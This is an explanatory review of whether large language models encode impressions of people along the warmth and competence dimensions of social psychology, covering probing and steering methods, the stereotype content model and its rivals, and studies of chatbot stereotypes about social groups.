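# Whether Language Models Represent People Along the Dimensions of Social Psychology

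## The question and what it takes to answer it

Social psychologists have found that people judge one another largely on warmth (whether a person means well) and competence (whether the person can act on those intentions). A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adapts its answers to whoever is writing, so its internal computation must contain some information about that person. Researchers have begun to ask whether this information is organised along the same two dimensions.

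A new laptop owner might write, "I don't know much about computers. Could you help me set up my new laptop and get my email working?" The same request might instead begin "hey i dont no alot bout computors can u help me" and continue in that style. The misspelt version comes from *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025), which had Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, write a message from a "caring" and "unintelligent" user. The model supplied the bad spelling. Many human readers would also think the polished writer more capable, although both writers want the same help and neither is rude. When a model receives the two messages, does it encode a similar difference between the writers, and does that difference affect the help they get?

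Warmth is how well-intentioned a person or group seems, which covers both friendliness and trustworthiness. Competence is how able they seem to carry out their intentions. A skilled con artist is low in warmth and high in competence. The stereotype content model, one of several competing theories, was developed by the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues and holds that stereotypes vary mainly along these two dimensions. A stereotype is a generalisation about a group, while an impression is a judgement about one individual. Both dimensions differ from valence, which is how good or bad something seems overall, so a model could sort people into good and bad without distinguishing warmth from competence.

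The question matters in practice because of stereotyped treatment, which is a difference in a model's answers or decisions caused by a group stereotype rather than by the person's request or needs. If two numbers, warmth and competence, summarised how a model represents a person, an auditor could measure them for many kinds of user, predict who would get worse answers, and know what to correct. Otherwise, an audit based on them would miss some stereotyped treatment. For example, it would pass a model that rated a man and a woman as equally warm and competent but steered them towards different careers because it encoded gender separately.

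### Activations, directions and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the numbers to compute a result, which it adds to the list. The lists at each layer are the model's activations. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B has 24 layers and uses 2,880 numbers per token (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*).

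To illustrate the method, suppose a researcher gives a toy model eight messages, one for each combination of a friendly or hostile writer, a skilled or unskilled writer, and a question about computers or money. At one layer, the model represents each message as three numbers. The first is 2 for friendly writers and −2 for hostile ones, the second is 1 for skilled writers and −1 for unskilled ones, and the third is 6 for questions about computers and −6 for questions about money. The polished laptop request gives (2, 1, 6) and the misspelt one gives (2, −1, 6).

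A direction is a line through this space along which one property increases or decreases. In the toy model, warmth has the direction (1, 0, 0) and competence has (0, 1, 0). In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers look for them with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that learns a weight for each number from labelled examples. To score a message, the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. With the weights (0, 1, 0), it scores the polished request at 1 and the misspelt one at −1, and the rule "above zero means competent" sorts all eight messages correctly. Researchers test a real probe on messages it did not learn from.

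Searching a model for linear directions that represent features assumes that such directions exist. This assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which some features have approximately linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority do. A search for warmth and competence requires only the weak form, as long as these two features are among those with directions. Similarly, the argument in *From Weights to Activations* (2026) for changing a model's behaviour through directions does not require the hypothesis to hold for every concept, layer or model.

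Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. For directions u and v it is (u · v) / (|u| |v|), the sum of the products of their matching numbers divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for directions that are the same, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Warmth and competence in the toy model have a cosine similarity of 0. If politeness has its own direction, (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length 1, its cosine similarity is 0.8 with warmth and 0.6 with competence.

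Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model runs, to see what changes in its output. If the researcher adds two units of competence to the misspelt request, its activation changes from (2, −1, 6) to (2, 1, 6), the same as that of the polished request. From that layer on, nothing in the toy model distinguishes the two writers. Adding five units of politeness adds (4, 3, 0), so warmth rises by 4 and competence by 3, although the researcher meant to change neither. This side effect is called spillover. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) found spillover in real models, where the cosine similarity between two directions strongly predicted the sign and size of the effect.

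Making two directions perpendicular does not always separate their effects. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) removed the overlap between a direction for a warm conversational manner and one for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Steering against sycophancy still made the model less warm, presumably because warmth and sycophancy remained linked in ways that a single shared direction does not capture.

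The principal components of a set of vectors are the directions that account for the most variation, in descending order. In the toy model, the variances are 4 for warmth, 1 for competence and 36 for the topic of the message, which add up to 41. The first principal component is therefore topic, with 36/41 or 88% of the variation. Warmth has 10% and competence 2%. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first principal component of these directions accounted for 26% of their variation, and the emotions' positions along it correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is.

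A researcher names each component after seeing what lies at either end. Probes have a related weakness, since the researcher chooses the labels. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that directions reflect the probabilities of the answers a model might give. On that view, a label such as "competence" fits a direction only as far as the label happens to correspond to those answers.

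All of these methods need access to a model's activations. Outsiders have it only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Deas and McKeown chose three small open-weight models for this reason. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti probed four open models but could study GPT-5, a commercial model, only through what it wrote. Sofroniew and colleagues work at Anthropic, so they could examine the company's own model. Nearly everything known about how models represent people therefore comes from open-weight models, and outsiders cannot check whether it holds for the leading commercial ones.

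### Four things a model can represent

To ask whether a model represents warmth is to leave out whose warmth. It could be any of the following:

- a trait word, such as "friendly", as an item of vocabulary;
- a social group, such as nurses or bankers;
- a character that the model plays, including the helpful assistant that it plays by default;
- the user it is talking to.

Research on trait words mostly examines what the words mean. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* compared the positions of 360 words on 32 scales with human ratings of the same words. A model could match those ratings well without ever applying the words to a person. Associations between traits and a social group are closer to a stereotype, but a model may have them without applying them to a particular member of the group.

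Characters are a separate case. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) took its trait directions from a model as it spoke in the role of fictional characters with opposite traits. The warm manner in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* also belongs here because it is the model's own way of speaking, not a judgement of the user. Results may not transfer even between kinds of character. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that when Google's Gemma 3 4B played an assigned persona, it kept a core of internal features associated with the default assistant, but characters in stories it narrated lacked that core.

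Studies of the user try to read what the model encodes about the person typing. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, reads 13 user attributes from three open-weight models. These studies have to distinguish the user from other people mentioned in the conversation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti therefore wrote training messages in which a poor user adds "my neighbor is rich", so that the probe would learn to attribute the wealth to the neighbor rather than the user.

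Sofroniew and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a finding about one person in a conversation may not hold for another. They generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant each had a separately chosen emotion, and extracted one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the listener's. The two sets were nearly at right angles, so a probe for the speaker's anger would pick up very little of the listener's. Yet the emotions were related to each other in much the same way in both sets, with fear close to anxiety and far from joy.

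The same directions also applied whether the speaker was the human, the assistant or a generic "Person 1". The point in the conversation at which a probe reads the user's representation therefore matters, because the user is the present speaker during the request and the other party during the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions, which pass quickly, so their findings may not hold for impressions of character. Still, a study of characters played by a model might correctly describe how the model arranges traits without helping to find where it encodes the user's traits.

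### Four tests of a match

Researchers who report that a model "has" warmth and competence may mean any of four things.

- Readability: a probe can recover the dimension from the activations.
- Prominence: the dimension accounts for much of the variation among them.
- Arrangement: traits lie around the dimension as they do in human judgement, with "kind" near "honest" and far from "cruel".
- Use: the model draws on the dimension when it answers.

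Readability is the easiest to show and to overrate. A spelling checker could tell the two laptop requests apart, so a probe that does the same has not necessarily found an impression of the writer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) examined a well-known set of probes for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which had reached accuracies of 94 to 98%. A classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without a language model, reached 92 to 98%. Language models had written those conversations while playing users with each attribute, and their wording revealed the attribute. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. To be persuasive, a probe would have to be more accurate than a classifier that uses only the wording, or be tested on messages that do not reveal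 the trait.

A probe can also read a dimension that accounts for little of the variation in a model's activations. In the toy model, competence accounts for 2% of the variation, and the probe reads it without error. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found the same pattern in speech models. They reversed the usual procedure by reconstructing the activations from known properties of the recording, then measured how much worse the reconstruction became when they left one property out. In a model fine-tuned to transcribe speech, a probe could still identify the speaker from the top layers, but leaving out the speaker's identity hardly worsened the reconstruction.

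A prominent dimension in a model may also arrange traits differently than people do. Suppose a model places "kind" at 3 on a line, "cruel" at −3 and "honest" at −2, perhaps because honest people in its training text often deliver bad news. The line accounts for all the variation among the three words, and one could fairly call it warm to cold, but most people would put "honest" at the warm end. To compare the two arrangements, researchers tabulate the similarity of every pair of traits in the model, do the same for human ratings, and correlate the two tables.

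The test of use bears most directly on how a model treats people, and a good score for arrangement does not show that a model would pass it. Geng and colleagues say that the matching geometry in their own comparison does not establish that the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a large gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. The study trained very small models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read from the activations how deeply nested each position was, but erasing that direction had almost no effect on performance. Blocking the link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. However, further interventions indicated that the models did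 use depth to work out which link to make, so the lack of change after erasing a direction in one place is weaker evidence of disuse than it looks.

An attribute can also account for little of the variation in a model's representations and still matter to its answers. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to make two yes-or-no judgements, one easy and one hard, and made both perfectly on new data. In the last layer before the output, the easy judgement accounted for over 50% of the variation and the hard one for about 5%. A principal component analysis would make it look as if the network mainly makes the easy judgement. So even if warmth and competence are the two largest components of a model's representation of people, an attribute that accounts for much less of the variation may matter as much to its answers.

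A model can use information that a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this for image models that count objects. Replacing the activations for certain image regions with those from another picture changed the models' count, although probes recovered little about the count from those regions. So a model could still use information about a person's competence even if a probe fails to find it in the model's activations.

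## The human evidence for warmth and competence

### Where the two dimensions come from

To test whether a model represents people as humans do, researchers need to know how humans represent them. Psychologists began with lists of trait words. In *Forming Impressions of Personality*, Asch (1946) described a capable person to participants and varied one word of the description. Participants thought the person wise when he was described as "warm" and sly when he was described as "cold".

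Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan (1968), in *A Multidimensional Approach to the Structure of Personality Impressions*, asked participants to sort 64 traits into sets that one person would be likely to have. They treated two traits as closer the more often participants put them together, then used multidimensional scaling to place all the traits on a map that matched these distances as nearly as possible. One axis ran from socially bad to socially good, with "warm", "honest" and "helpful" at the good end. The other ran from intellectually bad to intellectually good, with "skilful", "intelligent" and "scientific" at the good end. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, identify the two axes with warmth and competence and describe them as nearly at right angles. On their reading, Asch had changed a capable person's position on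 the social axis but not on the intellectual axis.

A sorting task can only reveal dimensions that its words cover, so evidence from people's own descriptions matters more. Cuddy and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Bogdan Wojciszke in which the two dimensions accounted for about 82% of the variation in overall impressions of familiar people. They also report a reanalysis of four studies, spread over 75 years, in which American students picked adjectives for ten ethnic groups. Judges classed 17 of the adjectives as warmth, 33 as competence and 34 as neither. The two dimensions covered about 60% of the adjectives, leaving out a good deal of stereotype content.

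### The stereotype content model

Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) applied the two dimensions to social groups in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*. In their first study, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups on traits such as "intelligent" and "sincere", using a five-point scale. The researchers asked how American society views each group, because people are reluctant to report their own prejudices.

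In both samples, roughly half of the groups had a mixed stereotype, scoring high on one dimension and low on the other. The students rated rich people 1.7 points higher on competence than on warmth, and housewives 1.5 points higher on warmth than on competence. Poor people and welfare recipients scored low on both, which came closest to the older idea of prejudice as plain dislike. A second study, of 148 students, added groups that the participants belonged to, such as students and the middle class, and these scored high on both.

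Fiske and colleagues also proposed that people infer a group's competence from its status and its lack of warmth from competition. On this account, people assume that a group with prestigious jobs is able and that a group which takes resources from others intends harm. In the first study, the correlation between status and competence across the 23 groups was 0.98 for students and 0.97 for the other adults. The correlation between competition and warmth was −0.68 for students and −0.53 for the other adults.

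Those figures come from ratings averaged over all participants, which removes individual disagreement. Within a single participant's ratings, status and competence still correlated at 0.83 for students and 0.64 for the others, but competition and warmth correlated at only −0.22 and −0.11. Similarly, a pattern that appears in a language model after averaging over hundreds of prompts may be weak in the model's representation of any one user.

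Correlations don't show whether people infer the traits from a group's position or the position from the traits. Cuddy and colleagues describe an experiment that addresses this question, in which students read about a fictitious immigrant group. When the text described the group as high-status, students expected Americans to think its members more competent but no warmer. Describing the group as competitive lowered the warmth students expected Americans to see in its members, but not the competence.

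In a related experiment about individuals, the experimenters shuffled cards to decide which of two students would be "boss" and which "subordinate" in a trivia game. Participants rated a partner with the boss's card as more competent and denied that the set-up had influenced them. The result matters for research on user representations because these are about one person, while most of the evidence for the stereotype content model is about groups.

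Each combination of warmth and competence should also provoke its own emotion. In 2007 Cuddy, Fiske and Glick added predictions about behaviour, which they named the BIAS map, short for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". Someone's warmth should determine whether others actively help or harm them, and their competence should determine whether others passively help or harm them. Active help means assisting or protecting someone, and active harm means attacking or harassing them. Passive help means cooperating with someone because it is convenient, and passive harm means ignoring, excluding or demeaning them.

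| Warmth | Competence | Examples from the US studies | Emotion | Predicted treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Middle-class people, students | Admiration | Active and passive help |
| High | Low | Elderly people, disabled people | Pity | Active help, passive harm |
| Low | High | Rich people, Asian people | Envy | Passive help, active harm |
| Low | Low | Homeless people, welfare recipients | Contempt | Active and passive harm |

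The emotions linked to each group matched the predictions, with some exceptions. When Fiske and colleagues asked 55 students what each group makes people feel, pity for the warm but less competent groups averaged 3.66 out of 5, well above any other emotion. But the students also rated pity (3.39) above the predicted contempt (2.50) for the groups low on both dimensions, and admiration slightly above the predicted envy for the competent but cold groups.

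A telephone survey of 571 American adults tested the BIAS map with questions about how Americans treat 20 groups. Across the groups, warmth correlated at 0.73 with active help and −0.55 with active harm, while competence correlated at 0.77 with passive help and −0.68 with passive harm. Warmth also correlated with passive help, at 0.45, so the two dimensions did not divide perfectly between active and passive behavior. Experiments with invented groups and imagined project partners also produced the predicted pattern. However, participants in all of this work only reported how people behave or how they themselves would behave, and researchers did not observe the behavior directly.

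### Rival accounts

Participants in the 2002 study rated groups on traits chosen to measure warmth and competence, so no third kind of trait could have emerged. In *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) removed this restriction. In seven studies with 4,451 participants, they collected judgements of how similar groups are to one another and worked out the dimensions from those.

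The first dimension was agency, which here means power and socioeconomic success and resembles a combination of competence and status. The second was beliefs, from conservative to progressive. Communion, or warmth, was not a separate dimension. People saw groups near the middle of the other two as more communal than groups at the extremes.

A linear probe could therefore miss warmth in a model that stored only agency and beliefs, even though the model held enough information to work it out. Suppose three groups have belief scores of −2, 0 and 2, and people rate their warmth at 1, 3 and 1. No single weight on the belief score can reproduce those ratings, because warmth rises and then falls as the score increases.

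The two camps later collaborated. In *Groups' Warmth Is a Personal Matter* (2020), Koch, Fiske and others found that people agree fairly well about a group's status and beliefs but much less about its warmth, partly because they find groups that share their own beliefs warmer. Averaging over people with opposite politics therefore hides some of the warmth each of them sees. This partly explains why warmth looked weak in the similarity data. It also makes a single human warmth rating a doubtful target for a model to match when the group has a clear political leaning.

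Other psychologists accept the two dimensions but split them. Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007), in *Group Virtue*, split warmth into morality and sociability and found that morality counted for more when people evaluated their own group. Abele, Hauke and colleagues (2016), in *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, also split competence into ability and assertiveness. Among 1,808 people in Asia, Australia, Europe and the United States who rated themselves, a two-factor model and a four-factor model both fitted well. The choice between two and four therefore depends partly on how much detail is needed. For example, a charming swindler and a gruff but honest mechanic might get the same warmth score, so someone choosing whom to trust with money would need a separate score for morality.

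Impressions of faces vary along a different set of dimensions. Lin, Keles and Adolphs (2021), in *Four Dimensions Characterize Attributions from Faces*, had people rate 100 faces on 100 trait words, whereas earlier studies of faces had used only 12 to 18. They found four dimensions, which they called warmth, competence, femininity and youth. A second study in several regions of the world partly reproduced these. Femininity and youth may have stood out because faces show sex and age directly. Many messages to a chatbot also contain cues to the writer's gender or age, so these might well be similarly prominent in a model's representation of the writer.

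The number of dimensions grows further when people describe groups in their own words. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, collected free descriptions and classified them by computer. Sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness were common, but so were topics that the usual models omit, such as health, appearance and deviance from social norms. Adding the free descriptions to the rating scales improved predictions of participants' attitudes towards the groups.

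Cuddy and colleagues claim only that warmth and competence account for much of the variation in stereotypes, and they accept that stereotypes also have particular contents with their own histories. That is a reasonable defence of the two dimensions as a summary, but an audit based on the two scores could still miss a stereotype about a group's health.

### Whether the scales measure two things

In *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022) reanalysed published data and found that the expected two-factor structure often fitted poorly. The scales also often failed a test of whether their items work the same way for different groups. "Confident", for instance, might suggest ability in a surgeon and arrogance in a banker. If so, the same competence score would mean different things for the two groups, making a ranking by competence hard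 to interpret.

Some earlier evidence is more favorable to the scales. *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map* (2020) tested them on Roma and Hungarian people, asking some participants for society's view of these groups and others for their own. In every condition, the warmth items were consistent with one another, and so were the competence items, but the two scales could still measure largely the same thing.

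The obvious candidate for that common element is valence. Sayans-Jiménez, Cuadrado and colleagues (2017), in *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes*, asked 909 people in two Spanish towns about Roma people, firefighters or people with Down syndrome. They treated each answer as the sum of two influences and some error:

rating of "honest" = a × overall evaluation + b × morality + error

The overall evaluation affects every item, morality affects only the moral items, and the weights a and b differ between items. Models of this form fit the answers better than models with only competence, morality and sociability. So an apparent judgement of someone's competence is partly a judgement of whether they are good or bad in general.

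The same data show why valence cannot be the whole story. Averaged over the items of each scale, on which 7 is the maximum, the ratings were:

| Group | Competence | Morality | Sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roma people | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Firefighters | 5.3 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| People with Down syndrome | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Participants rated Roma people and people with Down syndrome as about equally competent but gave them very different ratings for morality. They also rated Roma people as considerably more sociable than moral, a prejudice that a single warmth score would partly conceal.

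The share of variation that valence (overall favourability) accounts for depends on how closely warmth and competence correlate. If both have the same variance and correlate at r, the first principal component is their sum and accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation. The second is their difference and accounts for the rest. *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China*, which had more than 1,300 participants in its main survey, found a correlation of 0.585. At that correlation, valence would account for 79% of the variation and the contrast between warmth and competence for 21%. The study also found that 35 of the 41 groups had mixed stereotypes. Both findings can hold because warmth and competence ratings can rise together across groups while most groups still rate noticeably higher on one than the other.

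A large good-to-bad component in a model would therefore not be evidence against warmth and competence. The human ratings would produce one too. Warmth and competence describe the same plane as the large component and the smaller one, with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. Cuddy and colleagues suspect that a similar rotation relates their dimensions to evaluation, potency and activity, an older scheme for the meanings of words. To distinguish warmth and competence from valence, one has to test whether the smaller component has any effect.

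The correlation between warmth and competence also changes with the task. Cuddy and colleagues cite work by Charles Judd and others that found a negative correlation, especially when people compared two targets. A person who has called one group more able may compensate by calling the other nicer. So a researcher who asks a model to compare two groups may find a different correlation from one who asks about each group separately.

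Some parts of the theory hold across cultures better than others. In surveys from 17 nations, Cuddy and colleagues found that status predicted competence in every sample, with an average correlation of 0.77. In all seven samples that rated elderly people, including those from Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, participants saw them as more warm than competent. But competition predicted low warmth only weakly, with an average correlation of −0.17, and the relationship was significant in 70% of the samples. They attribute this to their questions, which covered competition for money and power but omitted conflicts of values. The Chinese study found a much stronger correlation of −0.77, so the weak average may partly reflect the method. The claim that groups at the centre of society score high on both dimensions seems to hold mainly in Western countries.

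### Whether the ratings predict treatment

In *Predicting human behavior toward members of different social groups* (Jenkins, Karashchuk and colleagues, 2018), participants divided money between themselves and recipients from different social groups. Stereotypes about each group's warmth and competence predicted the divisions in different ways. *Impression management in distributive justice* (2026) summarises such results by saying that people tend to avoid ending up with more than a warm recipient or less than a competent one.

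A standard formula from economics shows how impressions of warmth and competence could have separate effects on one decision. Suppose a person values an outcome at their own payment, minus b for each dollar they are ahead and a for each dollar they are behind. In an invented example, they choose between $10 each and a split of $14 for themselves and $6 for the recipient. The equal split is worth 10 to them. If the recipient is warm and b is 0.6, the unequal split is worth 14 − 0.6 × 8 = 9.2, so they choose the equal one. If the recipient is cold and b is 0.2, the unequal split is worth 12.4, so they choose that instead. Competence would affect a, with each dollar behind a more competent recipient reducing the outcome's value by more.

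Jenkins and colleagues then applied their approach to two sets of field data, which The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education describes in *Neuroscientists Create a Computational Model to Predict Discrimination Based on Stereotypes*. One recorded which job applicants in Canada received callbacks from employers, and the other recorded how American professors replied to students who asked for mentoring. In both, the names suggested different ethnic groups, and perceived warmth and competence predicted how people with those names fared.

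Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues (2024) found a weaker result in a larger test, *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates*. They gathered 21 North American experiments in which researchers had sent employers matched applications that differed in a name or another social signal. A separate group of 787 people rated the names and signals for warmth and competence without seeing the applications, and the employers never saw these ratings.

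In the eight experiments that varied names, warmth and competence correlated so strongly (0.78) that Gallo and colleagues combined them into principal components. The first component, overall favourability, correlated with callbacks at 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation. The second, the contrast between warmth and competence, had no reliable effect, although the estimate was too imprecise to exclude one. These results best support the conclusion that employers preferred names that people like in general, but they don't establish whether distinguishing warmth from competence helps explain callbacks.

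The result also varied widely between experiments. Gallo and colleagues estimate that the correlation in a new study could be anywhere from −0.40 to 0.81. For signals other than names, such as sexuality, parenthood or wealth, favourability did not reliably predict callbacks. Of four experiments on sexuality, two found a positive relationship and two a negative one. Some of these categories had few signals, and raters disagreed about others, so measurement problems may partly explain the failure to predict callbacks.

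The results for race are also hard to explain. Applicants with Black names received about 20% fewer callbacks in these experiments, a difference just short of statistical significance, and a larger meta-analysis that Gallo and colleagues cite found a gap of 32%. Yet ratings of Black and white names, like those of male and female names, differed by only 2 to 7 points on a 100-point scale. Either small differences in these ratings go with large differences in treatment, or employers reacted to something the ratings did not measure.

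The evidence that warmth and competence have separate effects is clearer when people choose partners for a known task. In *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation* (2025), participants talked briefly online and then picked partners. They favoured competent partners for a task that required skill and warm ones for a task that required trust. However, their impressions were not accurate, as those who had seemed warmer did not go on to cooperate more.

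These studies suggest a standard for claims about language models. Researchers should take their measure of warmth and competence from one source and their measure of treatment from another, as Gallo and colleagues did. The prediction should hold for groups and settings that were not used to build it, and researchers should report how widely it varies. It should also be better than a prediction from overall favourability alone. The human evidence from hiring does not meet this last condition, so a model study that met it would go beyond the hiring evidence.

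### What each theory predicts about a model

Psychologists designed these theories for people, not language models. But if a model has learned human habits of judgement from its training text, each theory implies a different pattern in the model's representations.

| Account | What to expect in a model |
|---|---|
| Stereotype content model | Separate directions for warmth and competence. Signs of status shift competence, and signs of competition shift warmth. |
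| Agency, beliefs and communion | Socioeconomic success and political beliefs are the most prominent dimensions. Warmth depends on closeness to the middle of both. |
| Four facets | "Honest" separates from "friendly", and "able" from "assertive". |
| Dimensions of faces | Gender and age are about as prominent as warmth and competence. |
| Free descriptions | Many dimensions, including health, appearance and deviance, add information that warmth and competence lack. |
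| Valence alone | One direction runs from bad to good. Once it is removed, little of warmth or competence remains. |

Well-chosen pairs of groups can distinguish between these predictions. In the third study by Fiske and colleagues, rich people scored 4.34 for competence and 2.48 for warmth, while housewives scored 3.06 and 3.94. Each group's two scores average to nearly the same value, 3.41 for rich people and 3.50 for housewives. A model that encoded only valence would therefore place the two groups close together, while a model that encoded warmth and competence separately would place them far apart.

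One way to test the theory of agency, beliefs and communion is to compare how a language model represents a conservative and a progressive who are equally successful and equally kind. The stereotype content model gives no reason to expect the two representations to differ, whereas Koch and colleagues would expect them to be far apart. Later work by Koch and colleagues with Fiske suggests also having the language model rate the same two people from a conservative's viewpoint and then from a progressive's. If the language model has learned how people judge warmth, its warmth ratings should change with the viewpoint much more than its success ratings.

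## How models rate social groups and where those ratings sit inside them

### What models associate with each group

The simplest way to find out how a language model rates social groups is to ask it. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three models to list 50 single-word characteristics that most Americans would think describe a group. The request did not mention warmth, competence or any other trait. They made it for each of 1,366 terms covering 87 social categories, so that "wealthy" and "millionaire", for example, both stood for rich people. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (which ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time) and Mixtral 8x7B, were chatbots. The third, Llama 3 8B, was a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not had the further training that makes a chatbot helpful and inoffensive.

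A clustering program then grouped the answers by meaning. Of the statistical criteria for choosing the number of clusters, six supported 2 and five supported 59. Nicolas and Caliskan chose 59 to keep more detail and matched the clusters to topics already known from human studies, such as morality, health and appearance. The resulting taxonomy has 14 dimensions, though that number depends partly on how finely one divides meanings. *What Are Chatbots’ Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025), a follow-up with a newer model, ChatGPT 4.5, also found 14.

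The 2024 study used dictionaries of more than 15,700 words to count how often each dimension came up. The human figures below come from earlier surveys in which people described the same categories in their own words. A word can belong to several dimensions, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Dimension | Humans | ChatGPT | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 17.7% | 20.9% | 17.7% | 16.8% |
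| Assertiveness | 14.2% | 19.9% | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| Morality | 15.8% | 17.0% | 17.3% | 24.7% |
| Sociability | 15.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Status | 9.4% | 9.4% | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Beliefs | 6.9% | 10.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% |
| Appearance | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Emotion | 7.6% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Health | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.5% |

The two facets of competence and the two facets of warmth were the four most common topics in every model's answers. Together they covered about 54% of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3. Warmth and competence covered a similar share, about 60%, when American students picked adjectives for ethnic groups. All 14 dimensions together covered between 88% and 94% of each model's answers.

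The models resembled people much more in which topics they raised than in how they judged groups on them. The share of answers about each dimension correlated at 0.93 or more with the human shares for every model. The direction of the answers, such as whether the morality words were mostly "honest" or mostly "dishonest", correlated with the human figures at only about 0.6. The largest disagreement was over deviance, where people mostly described groups as ordinary and all three models mostly described them as unusual.

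The chatbots were also more positive than people. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average valence of answers was 0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Mixtral. The Llama 3 base model averaged −0.03, which is not reliably different from zero. Nicolas and Caliskan suspect that chatbot training caused the difference. For the category of Black people, ChatGPT returned only warnings. A model's answers about a group therefore reflect both what it has learned about the group and what its developers have trained it not to write.

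To see which associations matter to a model's overall rating of a group, Nicolas and Caliskan also asked each model to rate from 1 to 5 how positively American society views each group. The average valence of the listed words explained 24% of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings. Adding scores for the separate dimensions raised this to 53%. The gain was smaller for Mixtral (from 28% to 43%) and Llama 3 (from 29% to 34%).

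The simpler prediction used valence alone, so these gains include any contribution from warmth and competence. Still, the results for individual dimensions suggest that other content matters too. In the full analysis for ChatGPT, beliefs, emotion and geographic origin each made a statistically significant contribution, but morality was the only facet of warmth or competence that did. Nicolas and Caliskan call the 1-to-5 rating the model's "internal" valence, though they obtained it by asking the model a question, not by measuring its activations.

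### How much of a stereotype is about competence

Two groups can seem equally competent even if competence is central to the stereotype of only one. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) measured two properties to capture this difference. Direction is whether the words about a dimension, such as competence or warmth, are positive or negative. Representativeness is the share of all the words describing a group that concern that dimension. If a model describes one group as "smart, assertive, warm" and another as "smart, friendly, warm", the direction is positive for both groups on both dimensions. But competence is more representative of the first group, because two of its three words are about competence, while two of the second group's are about warmth.

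In ChatGPT's lists, direction explained only 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence. Engineers and musicians had nearly the same positive direction for competence, but the lists for engineers contained more competence words. Likewise, words about competence were about as positive for Hispanic surnames as for white ones, but made up 31% of the answers for Hispanic surnames and 43% for white ones.

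Nicolas and Caliskan then tested whether representativeness helps predict a model's overall rating of a group. They compared three regressions, each extending the previous one, and the last lets the effect of direction depend on representativeness. Besides ChatGPT, they used SBERT, a smaller model that turns text into vectors, and calculated its ratings from those vectors.

| Predictors (for both warmth and competence) | Variation explained, ChatGPT | Variation explained, SBERT |
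|---|---|---|
| Direction | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Direction and representativeness | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| Both, and their interaction | 31.6% | 33.7% |

The direction of the competence words ChatGPT listed for a group predicted the group's overall rating well when it listed many of them, but barely when it listed relatively few. Part of this may be due to measurement, since an average over three words is less reliable than an average over thirty. Even so, the result shows a gap in the usual rating scales, which record only direction. A probe trained on such ratings has the same gap, so it could give the engineer and the musician the same competence score even though the model associates competence far more with one of them.

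### From word vectors to direct ratings

Researchers applied the stereotype content model to language technology before chatbots became common. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021) defined warmth and competence in an embedding space with seed words, such as "confident" and "assertive" for competence. It then located stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words for 58 groups along the two dimensions.

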